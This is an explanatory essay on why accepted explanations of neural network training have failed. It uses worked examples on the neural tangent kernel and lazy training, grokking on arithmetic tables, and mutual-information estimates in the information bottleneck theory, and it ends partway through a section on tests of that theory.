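# Why deep learning explanations fail: toy settings, estimator artifacts and confounded ablations

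## What explanations of neural network training claim, and how they can fail

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, large mathematical functions built from many layers, on large amounts of data. It is used to build chatbots, image classifiers and translation systems. Researchers found most of its methods by trial and error, and explanations of why they work came afterwards. Several of those explanations became widely accepted, then failed a direct test or turned out to hold only for the kind of network where they were first found.

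### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, dataset, objective and learning rule. The architecture arranges simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the results and puts the sum through a nonlinear *activation function*. Without that function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could. The function tanh squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, so its curve flattens at both ends. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is flat only below zero. A network's *activations* are the numbers its units output for a given input.

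The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden ReLU unit and one output. In this example, both weights are 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 1. The hidden unit computes 0.5 × 2 = 1, ReLU leaves that at 1, and the output is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The *loss* measures how wrong the output is. Here it is half the squared error, 0.5 × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

The *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For the second weight, it is the error times the activation, or −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. For the first, it is the error times the second weight times the slope of the activation function times the input, or −0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = −0.5. Both are negative, so raising the weights lowers the loss. The learning rule multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from that weight. With a learning rate of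 0.1, both weights move to 0.55, the output rises to 0.605 and the loss falls to about 0.078. Training repeats this step, often hundreds of thousands of times.

The slope in that product depends on the activation function. ReLU has slope 1 for every positive sum. The slope of tanh is about 0.42 at a sum of 1, but only about 0.0002 at a sum of 5, so there the weight feeding the unit practically stops changing. A theory about units stuck on the flat ends of tanh may therefore be right about tanh networks but irrelevant to positive sums in a ReLU network.

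Real networks have millions to trillions of weights, and computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) instead averages the gradient over a random batch of examples. The number of examples in the batch is the *batch size*. The variance of the gradient noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so smaller batches give noisier gradients. For a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), researchers usually measure batch size in tokens.

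Learning rate, batch size and number of layers are *hyperparameters*, settings that a person picks and the gradient does not adjust. Hyperparameters interact. Simon and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for SGD that if you double both the learning rate and the batch size and halve the number of steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate therefore, in effect, also halves the learning rate.

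### Observation, mechanism and scope

Anyone with the code can record every weight, activation and gradient as a neural network trains. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that this complete arithmetic is in one sense a perfect explanation of the network, but a useless one, because it contains no general principle that would help with other networks.

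A useful explanation of neural network training combines three kinds of claim. "Networks with part X train faster" is an *observation*, "X works by doing Y" is a *mechanism*, and "this holds for neural networks in general" is a *scope claim*. Repeated runs with and without X can establish the observation, but they provide little evidence for the mechanism. Testing the mechanism requires an experiment that blocks Y while keeping X, or produces Y without X. The scope claim has to be tested on other networks.

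A good fit to the data is weak evidence for a mechanism. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrated this with a deliberately silly theory of double descent and grokking. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on and new examples right only much later. They rounded the weights, counted the prime numbers among them, and found that the count tracked test performance in examples of both. The correlation is real, but it is no reason to try to improve a network by giving it more prime weights.

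Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes reproducing a result from reproducing the inference drawn from it. A second team may rerun the original code and get the same numbers, but the wider conclusion can still fail under a somewhat different setup. This is roughly what happened to most of the well-known *overturned explanations*, meaning those whose central causal claim failed a direct test. The observation held up, but the explanation was wrong about its mechanism or scope.

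Proposed mechanisms often enter the literature without being tested. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that papers present speculation as explanation and that later papers repeat it as fact. Their main example is "internal covariate shift", the original account of why the technique batch normalization works. They also cite passages from Steinhardt's own earlier papers as examples.

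The scope of an explanation usually goes unstated, so readers have to infer it from what the experimenters held constant. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* by Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023), states that every hyperparameter held fixed in an experiment adds a caveat to the conclusion. For example, a study of layer count that uses only ReLU supports conclusions only about ReLU networks.

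### Four causes of failure and their tests

*Setting dependence* means that an explanation holds only for the activation function, task, architecture or model family in which someone found it. For example, a lab might show that X speeds up the training of tanh networks by keeping units off the flat ends of the function, but X might speed up ReLU networks just as much, even though ReLU has no flat upper end. Researchers can test for setting dependence by changing the setting, preferably to one where the proposed mechanism cannot operate. This test provided some of the evidence against the theory that networks learn by compressing information about their inputs.

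König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, would class this as a question of external validity, a social science term for whether a genuine effect carries over to the case of interest. Their examples include scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Several groups found that such a law holds only if the mix of training data stays the same.

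Some explanations fail because they describe an *estimator artifact*, a pattern that comes from how a quantity was measured rather than from the network. Suppose an algorithm for counting the concepts in a layer returns about a hundred for any input, and a researcher concludes that networks converge to a hundred concepts. The researcher could catch the error by using a different estimator, or by applying the same analysis to a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism in question.

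In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found with a standard analysis that parts of its brain predicted the emotional content. They had tested very many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from feeding 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of its activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether a review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations, also did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. The probe worked because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, and words like "awful" tend to appear in negative reviews. Probe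 results from a trained network should therefore be compared with those from a random network, not just with chance.

A network with random weights is only one possible null model. Comparing the trained network with a partly trained one, or with one that has a single block of layers reset, tests a narrower claim. But no null model helps when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as the deeper problem.

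A *confounded intervention* changes the factor of interest together with something else that could produce the result. In a hypothetical example, a team adds part X, lowers the learning rate to keep training stable, sees a better loss and credits X. This is a problem of what König and colleagues call internal validity, whether an estimate reflects a genuine causal effect. The remedy is to vary one factor while retuning the rest, but people tend to skip the retuning. Holding everything else identical does not make a comparison fair, because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, and a shared one favors whichever network it happens to suit. Google's guide therefore sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment: "scientific" ones, whose effect is being studied; "nuisance" ones, which the experimenter tunes separately for each value of the scientific ones; and fixed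 ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show how little it takes. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates, at two similar learning rates that practitioners might well pick. At the lower rate the original dataset won, on validation loss (loss on text kept out of training) and on downstream benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate the stricter version won. Their intuition comes from a single training step with learning rate η, where the change in validation loss is approximately

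Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val·∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ.

The first term measures how well the gradient from the training data lines up with the gradient on the validation data. The second measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step, with H the matrix of its second derivatives. Doubling the learning rate η doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so a dataset with better alignment but worse curvature reduces validation loss more than the other dataset at small learning rates and less at larger ones. Comparing the two datasets at only one learning rate would therefore have given a clear but misleading answer, even with every other setting identical.

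According to Google's guide, retuning more nuisance hyperparameters raises the risk of tuning each arm of a comparison too little and reaching the wrong conclusion. When the tuning budget is limited, some hyperparameters have to stay fixed, and the claim has to be narrowed to the values used.

The last of the four causes is *regime shift*, where the dominant mechanism changes as model size, data or training length grows. For example, X might help small models by giving them room to store facts, but help large models, which already have enough room, only by keeping training stable. Each explanation would be right at its own model size. Repeating the experiment at several sizes exposes the shift, but König and colleagues stress that small models alone cannot settle whether a finding carries over to large ones. If a behavior first appears above some size, experiments on smaller models cannot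 detect it.

Small models can look different from large ones merely because nobody tuned them enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, a range in which earlier work had found such laws unreliable. When they tried 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore tend to land further from the optimum on the small models, and may mistake the difference for an effect of size. Comparing several sizes is a proper test only if the researcher retunes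 the hyperparameters at each one.

### What a collection of failures can show

A collection of overturned explanations is a biased sample because it includes only explanations that failed. It can show how explanations go wrong, but not how often. Critics' examples are biased in other ways too. Lipton and Steinhardt chose theirs from the work of established researchers they admired, to spare junior researchers who could not easily reply.

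A collection of successful explanations would be just as easy to assemble, and Simon and colleagues have more or less done so. One of their cases concerns the *sharpness* of the loss, its curvature in the steepest direction. When researchers train a typical network on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. This threshold can be derived from a parabolic loss with curvature λ, where each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the steps overshoot by more each time. The loss of a real network is not a parabola, and later work explained how its higher-order terms push the weights back toward flatter regions, with predictions that closely match experiments. It is still unclear why the sharpness climbs in the first place in realistic networks. Neither kind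 of collection gives an actual failure rate, which would require drawing published explanations at random and testing each one.

A single case can involve several of the four causes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that new optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Many of the comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW as the baseline. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

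No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage of the best ones shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A confounded intervention had therefore inflated the original figures. The remaining advantage depended on model size, which is consistent with a regime shift but doesn't show which mechanism took over. The results probably also depend on the training setting. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizer Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse and attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer, where noise dominates and methods that average gradients, like Mars, have the edge, whereas Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million.

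## Theories of very wide networks and experiments on toy tasks

Theorists usually have to simplify the network to prove something about its training, and experimenters usually have to simplify the task to watch a mechanism closely. In both cases, the main risk is that the results depend on the simplified setting. The best-known example in theory is the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks with infinitely wide layers. The best-known example in experiments is grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic tables.

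### How a wide network turns into a linear model

When a network takes a gradient step on one training example, its outputs for other inputs change too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described training in terms of this side effect. Take the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights at an input x, do the same at another input x′, and multiply the two as a dot product:

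K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

With squared-error loss and a small learning rate η, a training step on x′ changes the output at x by about −η × K(x, x′) × (error at x′). K is a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The mathematics of learning with a fixed kernel is old and well understood.

In an ordinary network, K changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network with a smooth activation function, K stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. For squared error, training then follows a linear differential equation with a known solution. The error shrinks exponentially, fastest along the patterns in the data that the kernel weights most heavily.

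The proof relies on dividing the sum that enters each unit by √n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. A rough estimate for one hidden layer shows why. Each unit's contribution to the output has a factor of 1/√n, so the gradient for its incoming weight is about 1/√n, and training moves that weight by about 1/√n. Each unit then changes the output by about 1/n. These changes add up to about 1 over n units, which is enough to fit the data. The error of a linear approximation is about 1/√n × (1/√n)² per unit, or about 1/√n in total. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by around 0.01 and the approximation is off by around 1%.

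*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that width matters here only because it changes the scale of the model. Even a model with a single weight can become linear when its scale increases. One example is f = a(w² − 1), where a is the scale, w starts at 1 and the target output is 1. The output starts at 0, and training has to bring w to √(1 + 1/a). For a = 1, that is 1.414, but the linear approximation at the starting point, 2a(w − 1), would put w at 1.5, where the real model outputs 1.25. For a = 100, both values of w are about 1.005. The model's kernel is the squared slope, 4a²w², which doubles during training for a = 1 and rises by 1% for a = 100.

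The approximation becomes exact only as a goes to infinity, and in that limit the weight does not move at all. In a real network, the weights below a hidden unit determine which feature of the input it responds to. If those weights barely move, the network is limited to the random features it started with. Chizat and colleagues call this *lazy training*, and they guarantee it when a certain ratio is far below 1. The numerator is the distance from the initial output to the target times the size of the model's second derivative, and the denominator is the square of the size of its first derivative. In the example the ratio is 1/(2a), which is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.005 for a = 100.

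So a wide network need not be lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks of growing width m to imitate a small fixed network. Test error rose with m when they divided the output by √m, but stayed close to zero when they divided it by m.

### Tests on image classifiers

The mathematics is undisputed, but the theory's scope rests on a further claim that practical networks are close enough to the limit for the kernel to explain why they work. Chizat and colleagues tested this claim on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using two common convolutional networks (which slide the same small filters across the image). With ordinary training, a widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy and a widened ResNet reached 91.0%. With the output scaled up by 10⁷, which makes training lazy, the same architectures reached 61.7% and 56.7%.

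That gap overstates the case against the kernel. The lazy networks failed to fit even their own training images, scoring only 61.0% and 55.0% on them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the linearized loss is far flatter in some directions than in others and gradient descent moves slowly along the flat ones. The experiment therefore confounds the quality of the linear model with the difficulty of training it.

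Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by solving the infinite-width kernel regression exactly. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with finite networks trained at a small learning rate and without weight decay (which pulls every weight toward zero), the conditions under which the theory is most likely to hold.

| Architecture | Finite network, test accuracy | Infinite-width kernel, test accuracy |
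|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3% | 77.0% |

Pooling here means averaging each feature over the whole image before the last layer. The kernel beat the trained network by about ten points in two of the three cases, so theorists' common assumption that infinite networks do worse than finite ones does not hold in general. For the fully connected network, averaging the outputs of 64 separately initialized copies closed the gap, which suggests that random variation between runs was the main reason the finite network did worse. The trained network beat the kernel in the case with pooling, the architecture closest to what practitioners use. When Lee and colleagues trained a linearized version of that network by gradient descent, it reached only about 70% after more than 10 million steps. Slow optimization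 therefore probably caused at least part of the shortfall that Chizat and colleagues saw.

Common training practices also weakened the match between networks and kernels. Weight decay combined with early stopping raised the accuracy of the convolutional network without pooling to 67.1%, slightly above the kernel's. A large learning rate can break the correspondence too, even in wide networks.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence about the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same accuracy. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) measured the kernel itself on 25 random CIFAR-10 images, before and after training. If the theory applies, the two measurements should become more alike as the network gets wider. Fully connected networks mostly followed this prediction, and in a plain convolutional network the kernel hardly changed apart from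 its overall size. In wide ResNets, however, the two measurements became less alike as width increased.

The result depends on the measure used. The relative change in the kernel's entries was large and grew rapidly with width, even in the plain convolutional network. Nearly all of that change was a uniform rescaling, which has the same effect as a different learning rate, so it is not clear evidence against the theory. Goldblum and colleagues therefore relied on the correlation between the two kernels, which ignores scale. They traced the reversal in ResNets to the combination of batch normalization and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Removing either one stopped the correlation from falling with width, but did not make it rise as predicted.

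The claim about how widely the theory applies failed, because ResNets, which were among the best image classifiers of the time, worked well with a kernel that changed a great deal. This evidence is limited, since 25 images are a small sample, and no experiment at finite width can contradict a theorem about an infinite limit.

### What survives of the kernel theory

Arthur Jacot, who led the original work, also coauthored *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, in which Simon and colleagues write that the infinite-width limit behind the kernel is "not the right one to study". They object that hidden activations do not change in this limit, so it contains no feature learning. The limit also tends to overestimate how much data a network needs.

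Within its regime, the theory still explains how an architecture favors some functions over others, and it predicts the average test error of a linearized network from the structure of the data. Double descent and scaling laws appear in linearized models, so neither requires feature learning. Some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, happens close to the linear regime, which makes sense if the model already has the useful features.

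The failure also led researchers to a better limit. Dividing the output by n instead of √n makes each weight move further, so features develop even at infinite width. Researchers extended this idea to deep networks in the *maximal update parameterization*, a set of rules for how learning rates and initial weights should change with width. The best learning rate for a transformer (the architecture of most language models) falls with width under the usual conventions but stays nearly constant under these rules. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the asymptotic theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

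### Grokking on arithmetic tables

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the blanks of operation tables, such as division modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the structure from the equations alone. In the best-known run, they trained it on half of the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% near a million.

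Power and colleagues chose that run's settings to emphasize the delay. They turned off weight decay, although they used it in most of their other experiments and found that it more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most alternatives. When the network learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together.

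The early accounts concentrated on the *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that good solutions lie near some critical norm w_c, while solutions that merely fit the training data exist at any larger norm. A network that starts out too large quickly finds one of the latter, and then drifts inward only as fast as weight decay pulls it. With weight decay γ and initial norm w₀, the norm shrinks as w₀e^(−γt), so the delay is about

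t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Reducing γ from 1 to 0.03 should make the delay about 33 times as long. In a small regression task, the time to good test performance did vary inversely with γ, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on γ.

Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on tasks that don't normally show it. On handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. They also used little training data for the other two tasks, and multiplied the usual initial weights by 6 for film reviews and by 3 for predicting a property of molecules. The networks generalized late in each case, though less dramatically for the reviews. At standard initialization, the review and molecule networks did not grok. Holding the weight norm small nearly eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

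Networks grok arithmetic tables even at standard initialization, which needs a further explanation. According to Liu and colleagues, a network with a poor representation of the numbers has to memorize on the order of p² pairs to learn addition with p numbers, while one that places the numbers in order along a line needs only about p cases. Memorizing the pairs takes much larger weights, so an initialization suited to it is too large for the solution that generalizes.

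### Why one explanation is unlikely to cover every case

Without weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay. Yet the most famous run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and neither did the molecule experiment. Liu and colleagues appeal to implicit regularization, a tendency of the training procedure to favor smaller weights, but their formula does not give the strength of this tendency.

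Their main intervention is also confounded. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. Tripling the weights of a three-layer network therefore makes its output 27 times as large, which pushes it toward lazy training by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. The enlarged networks may have grokked because their norm was too high, or because they first fitted the data lazily, using their initial features, and learned better features later. Jeffares and van der Schaar trace the second explanation to Kumar and colleagues (2023) and Lyu and colleagues (2024). Keeping the norm small is ambiguous in the same way, because it also keeps the output small. An output multiplier like a in the one-weight example can separate the two explanations, because it makes a network lazier without changing its initial weights.

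Experiments on ordinary image classifiers are also inconclusive. Goldblum and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty that pulled the weight norm toward a fixed value, higher than the norm weight decay produced. The accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.1% to 94.9%. This is evidence against the rule that smaller weights generalize better, but it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who also expect the best norm to be above zero. In a ResNet without batch normalization, where the size of the weights affects the output more directly, the two accuracies were only 0.13 percentage points apart (91.55% and 91.42%).

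Rounding errors are another candidate explanation. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the *softmax*, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one's output is larger by 17. The exponential of the other output is then about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the first, so small that adding it to the first in standard 32-bit arithmetic leaves the total unchanged. The computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0, so learning can stall even though the network has only memorized. Jeffares and van der Schaar recount that Prieto and colleagues (2025) found instabilities of this kind while studying grokking and developed a more stable replacement for the softmax. Weight decay would then have a different role, because smaller weights keep the outputs from growing so far apart. Rounding errors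 in the softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because the digit classifiers of Liu and colleagues grokked with squared-error loss, which doesn't use a softmax.

A switch from lazy training to feature learning cannot explain every case of grokking either. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden features to learn, and in Gaussian processes, a kind of kernel method. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding input dimensions with spurious information. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model whose search for a solution weighs error against complexity.

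*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) divides all learning into fast curve fitting and slow compression, in which the network discards irrelevant detail about its inputs. In the paper's experiments, compression and generalization began at roughly the same time. But the experiments covered only two arithmetic tasks and did not test whether blocking compression would prevent generalization, so they show only a correlation. Together, the evidence suggests that "grokking" names a shape of learning curve that several mechanisms can produce.

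The shape depends partly on the metric. Liu and colleagues had no accuracy to plot in their regression task, so they counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01. If every error shrinks smoothly from 0.011 to 0.009, accuracy by that rule jumps from 0 to 100%. Kumar and colleagues noted that the effect often looks much less striking in plots of the loss. But the delay can also appear in the loss, so the metric does not create the whole effect. In the modular division run of Power and colleagues, the validation loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it came down.

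### Realistic training, and what toy cases are good for

According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed by mid-2025. De Mello Koch and Ghosh nevertheless call grokking surprisingly widespread. The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "grokking", which some researchers have extended to other late improvements. Resistance to adversarial inputs and performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, for example, can keep improving after ordinary validation accuracy has leveled off.

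The small-scale results suggest little grokking overall in language models, because more data shrinks the gap between memorizing and generalizing, and pretraining uses enormous amounts of text. But even a large corpus contains few examples of a rare skill. A model could memorize those examples early and generalize much later without any visible bump in the average loss. To show this, researchers would need more than a sudden late rise in a benchmark score. They would also need evidence that the model had fitted the relevant training examples long before the rise.

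Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that there is little value in explaining grokking, double descent or lottery tickets (small subnetworks that can be trained alone to match the full network) for their own sake. But these phenomena can help test broad theories, because they are extreme settings where a wrong theory is likely to fail. For example, the results on linear regression show that delayed generalization does not require feature learning.

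Simon and colleagues defend idealized models on different grounds. They note that physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom and the ideal gas, which are also unlike most real matter, and used them as starting points for harder cases. Much of this work rests on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit of being finite that nothing else can provide. They answer the objection that solvable models are far too primitive to explain a large language model by arguing that theories of small pieces, such as the rules for transferring learning rates, are already useful without a theory of the whole.

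The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, but they would treat a failed prediction on a toy task differently. Simon and colleagues expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and they accept those failures to keep the theory simple. Jeffares and van der Schaar think a broad theory should be tested on those cases. Simon and colleagues' position is reasonable only if theorists state a theory's limits before testing it, since otherwise they could dismiss any counterexample as too small or too artificial. The kernel theory met this standard fairly well. Its assumptions about width and scaling were explicit from the start, so others could quickly find where it stopped working.

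## The information bottleneck theory and the measurement of mutual information

The information bottleneck theory was harder to test than the kernel theory because one of its assumptions was in how its proponents measured a network. Between 2015 and 2017, Naftali Tishby and two collaborators proposed that networks generalize well because training makes them discard irrelevant details of their inputs. Their main evidence was a plot in which the layers of a small network first gained information about the input and then lost some of it. Much of the later research has been about what that plot measured.

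### Entropy, mutual information and the three claims

The *entropy* of a variable T is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A random choice among 4,096 equally likely inputs has 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. The *mutual information* between X and T is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about T:

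I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X),

where H(T|X) is the average uncertainty about T that remains. The measure is symmetric, so it is also the amount that someone who sees T can learn about X.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated each layer T of a network as a summary of the input X, used to predict the label Y. They plotted each layer on an *information plane*, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. A good summary lies high and to the left. It minimizes I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for one bit about the label. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, should keep the shape of the ears and discard the color of the carpet.

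They also argued that compression, meaning a low I(X;T), is necessary for generalization. With n training examples and |Y| classes, the training-set estimate of the information that the summary T carries about the label can be off by an amount on the order of K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of distinct values T can take. They approximated K as 2 to the power I(X;T), so removing six bits shrinks the possible error 64-fold. But this is a worst-case bound, so a network that doesn't compress has only a weak guarantee and may still generalize well.

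Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea experimentally in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, each with one of two labels. The layers had widths 12-10-7-5-4-3-2, including the input and the two output units, and the hidden units used tanh. To measure information, they divided each unit's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and computed the entropy of the resulting patterns of bin numbers.

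Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew three claims from this work. The two-phase claim is that training has a fitting phase, in which layers gain information about both input and label, followed by a compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. The generalization claim is that this compression is why deep networks do well on new data. The noise claim is that compression comes from the randomness of SGD. Early in training, the average gradient is large compared with its variation between batches. Later the variation dominates and the weights diffuse at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that diffusion makes the weights as random as a low training error allows, and that this also maximizes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input X that remains when the layer T is known. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, the layer's information about the input would fall.

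### Why a finite, changing value needs bins or noise

An ordinary trained network computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. Because tanh is strictly increasing, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, even in a layer of three units. The exact activations are therefore almost always enough to identify the input.

For continuous inputs, this makes the mutual information infinite. Once the bins are narrow enough, halving their width adds about one bit per independent direction, so the total grows without limit. For the 4,096 inputs of the original experiment, the true value is finite and stays at 12 bits in every tanh layer throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the rise and fall in the published plots must come from the estimate, since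 the true value could not change.

To get a finite value for mutual information that changes, an analyst has to ignore small differences between activations, either by sorting the activations into bins or by assuming added noise in the calculation, neither of which is part of how the network works.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used a minimal model to show how much the measured mutual information depends on binning. A single unit multiplies a normally distributed random number X by a weight w and applies tanh. The analyst then sorts the output into 30 equal bins, so that T = bin(tanh(wX)). X determines the bin, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of T, which cannot exceed log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

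For w = 5, the calculation goes as follows. The top bin begins at 14/15, or about 0.933, which tanh reaches when wX is 1.684. X therefore has to exceed 1.684/5 = 0.337, which happens 36.8% of the time. The bottom bin is equally likely. Together these two bins contribute 2 × 0.368 × log₂(1/0.368), or about 1.06 bits. The 28 bins between them share the remaining 26% of the inputs and contribute about 1.71 bits, for a total of roughly 2.8. The same calculation for other weights, and for a ReLU unit with bins of the same width, gives these values:

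| Weight w | tanh: inputs in the two end bins | tanh: information | ReLU: information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 0.9 | 6% | 4.9 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 50 | 97% | 1.3 bits | 6.3 bits |

With a small weight, the tanh outputs occupy only a few central bins. Near w = 0.9 they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. Larger weights push them onto the flat ends of the function, and for extremely large weights they fall in the two end bins with equal probability, so the bin number has 1 bit of entropy. A ReLU unit puts half of its inputs in the zero bin at any weight. Each doubling of a large weight spreads the other half over twice as many bins, which adds half a bit of entropy.

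A tanh network normally moves down this table as it trains. Its weights start small, which keeps tanh nearly linear, and they have to grow before the network can compute anything much more complex than a linear function. As they grow, the binned information rises and then falls. The minimal model shows the same rise and fall even though it has no labels, no training and no irrelevant details to discard.

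Saxe and colleagues then kept tanh and changed only the bins, spacing the edges evenly along wX instead of along the output, which puts many narrow bins near −1 and 1. Information now kept rising with the weight in the minimal model, and compression disappeared from most layers of the original network. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the smallest layers near the output lost any information, very late in training, when the units were so far out on the flat ends of tanh that rounding merged their values.

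Because mutual information estimates depend on the choice of bins or noise, they are also unreliable for comparing networks. A linear network with one hidden unit, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 1 and 3, so the two generalize identically. If X has variance 1 and the analyst assumes noise of variance 1 on the hidden unit, the information is ½ log₂(1 + 9), or about 1.7 bits, in the first network and ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits in the second.

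### Tests of the three claims

The minimal model predicts that ReLU networks will not compress. Saxe and colleagues reran the original code with ReLU and divided the range between the lowest and highest activations of the entire training run into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

Saxe et al. checked whether the small task or the crude estimator had caused the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. They trained a larger network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used a kernel density estimate, which treats each activation as the center of a small Gaussian cloud. The tanh layers compressed and the ReLU layers did not, although this comparison rested on a single training run. On the original task, an estimator based on distances between neighboring points gave a similar contrast. Softsign, which flattens at both ends more gradually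 than tanh, produced modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none.

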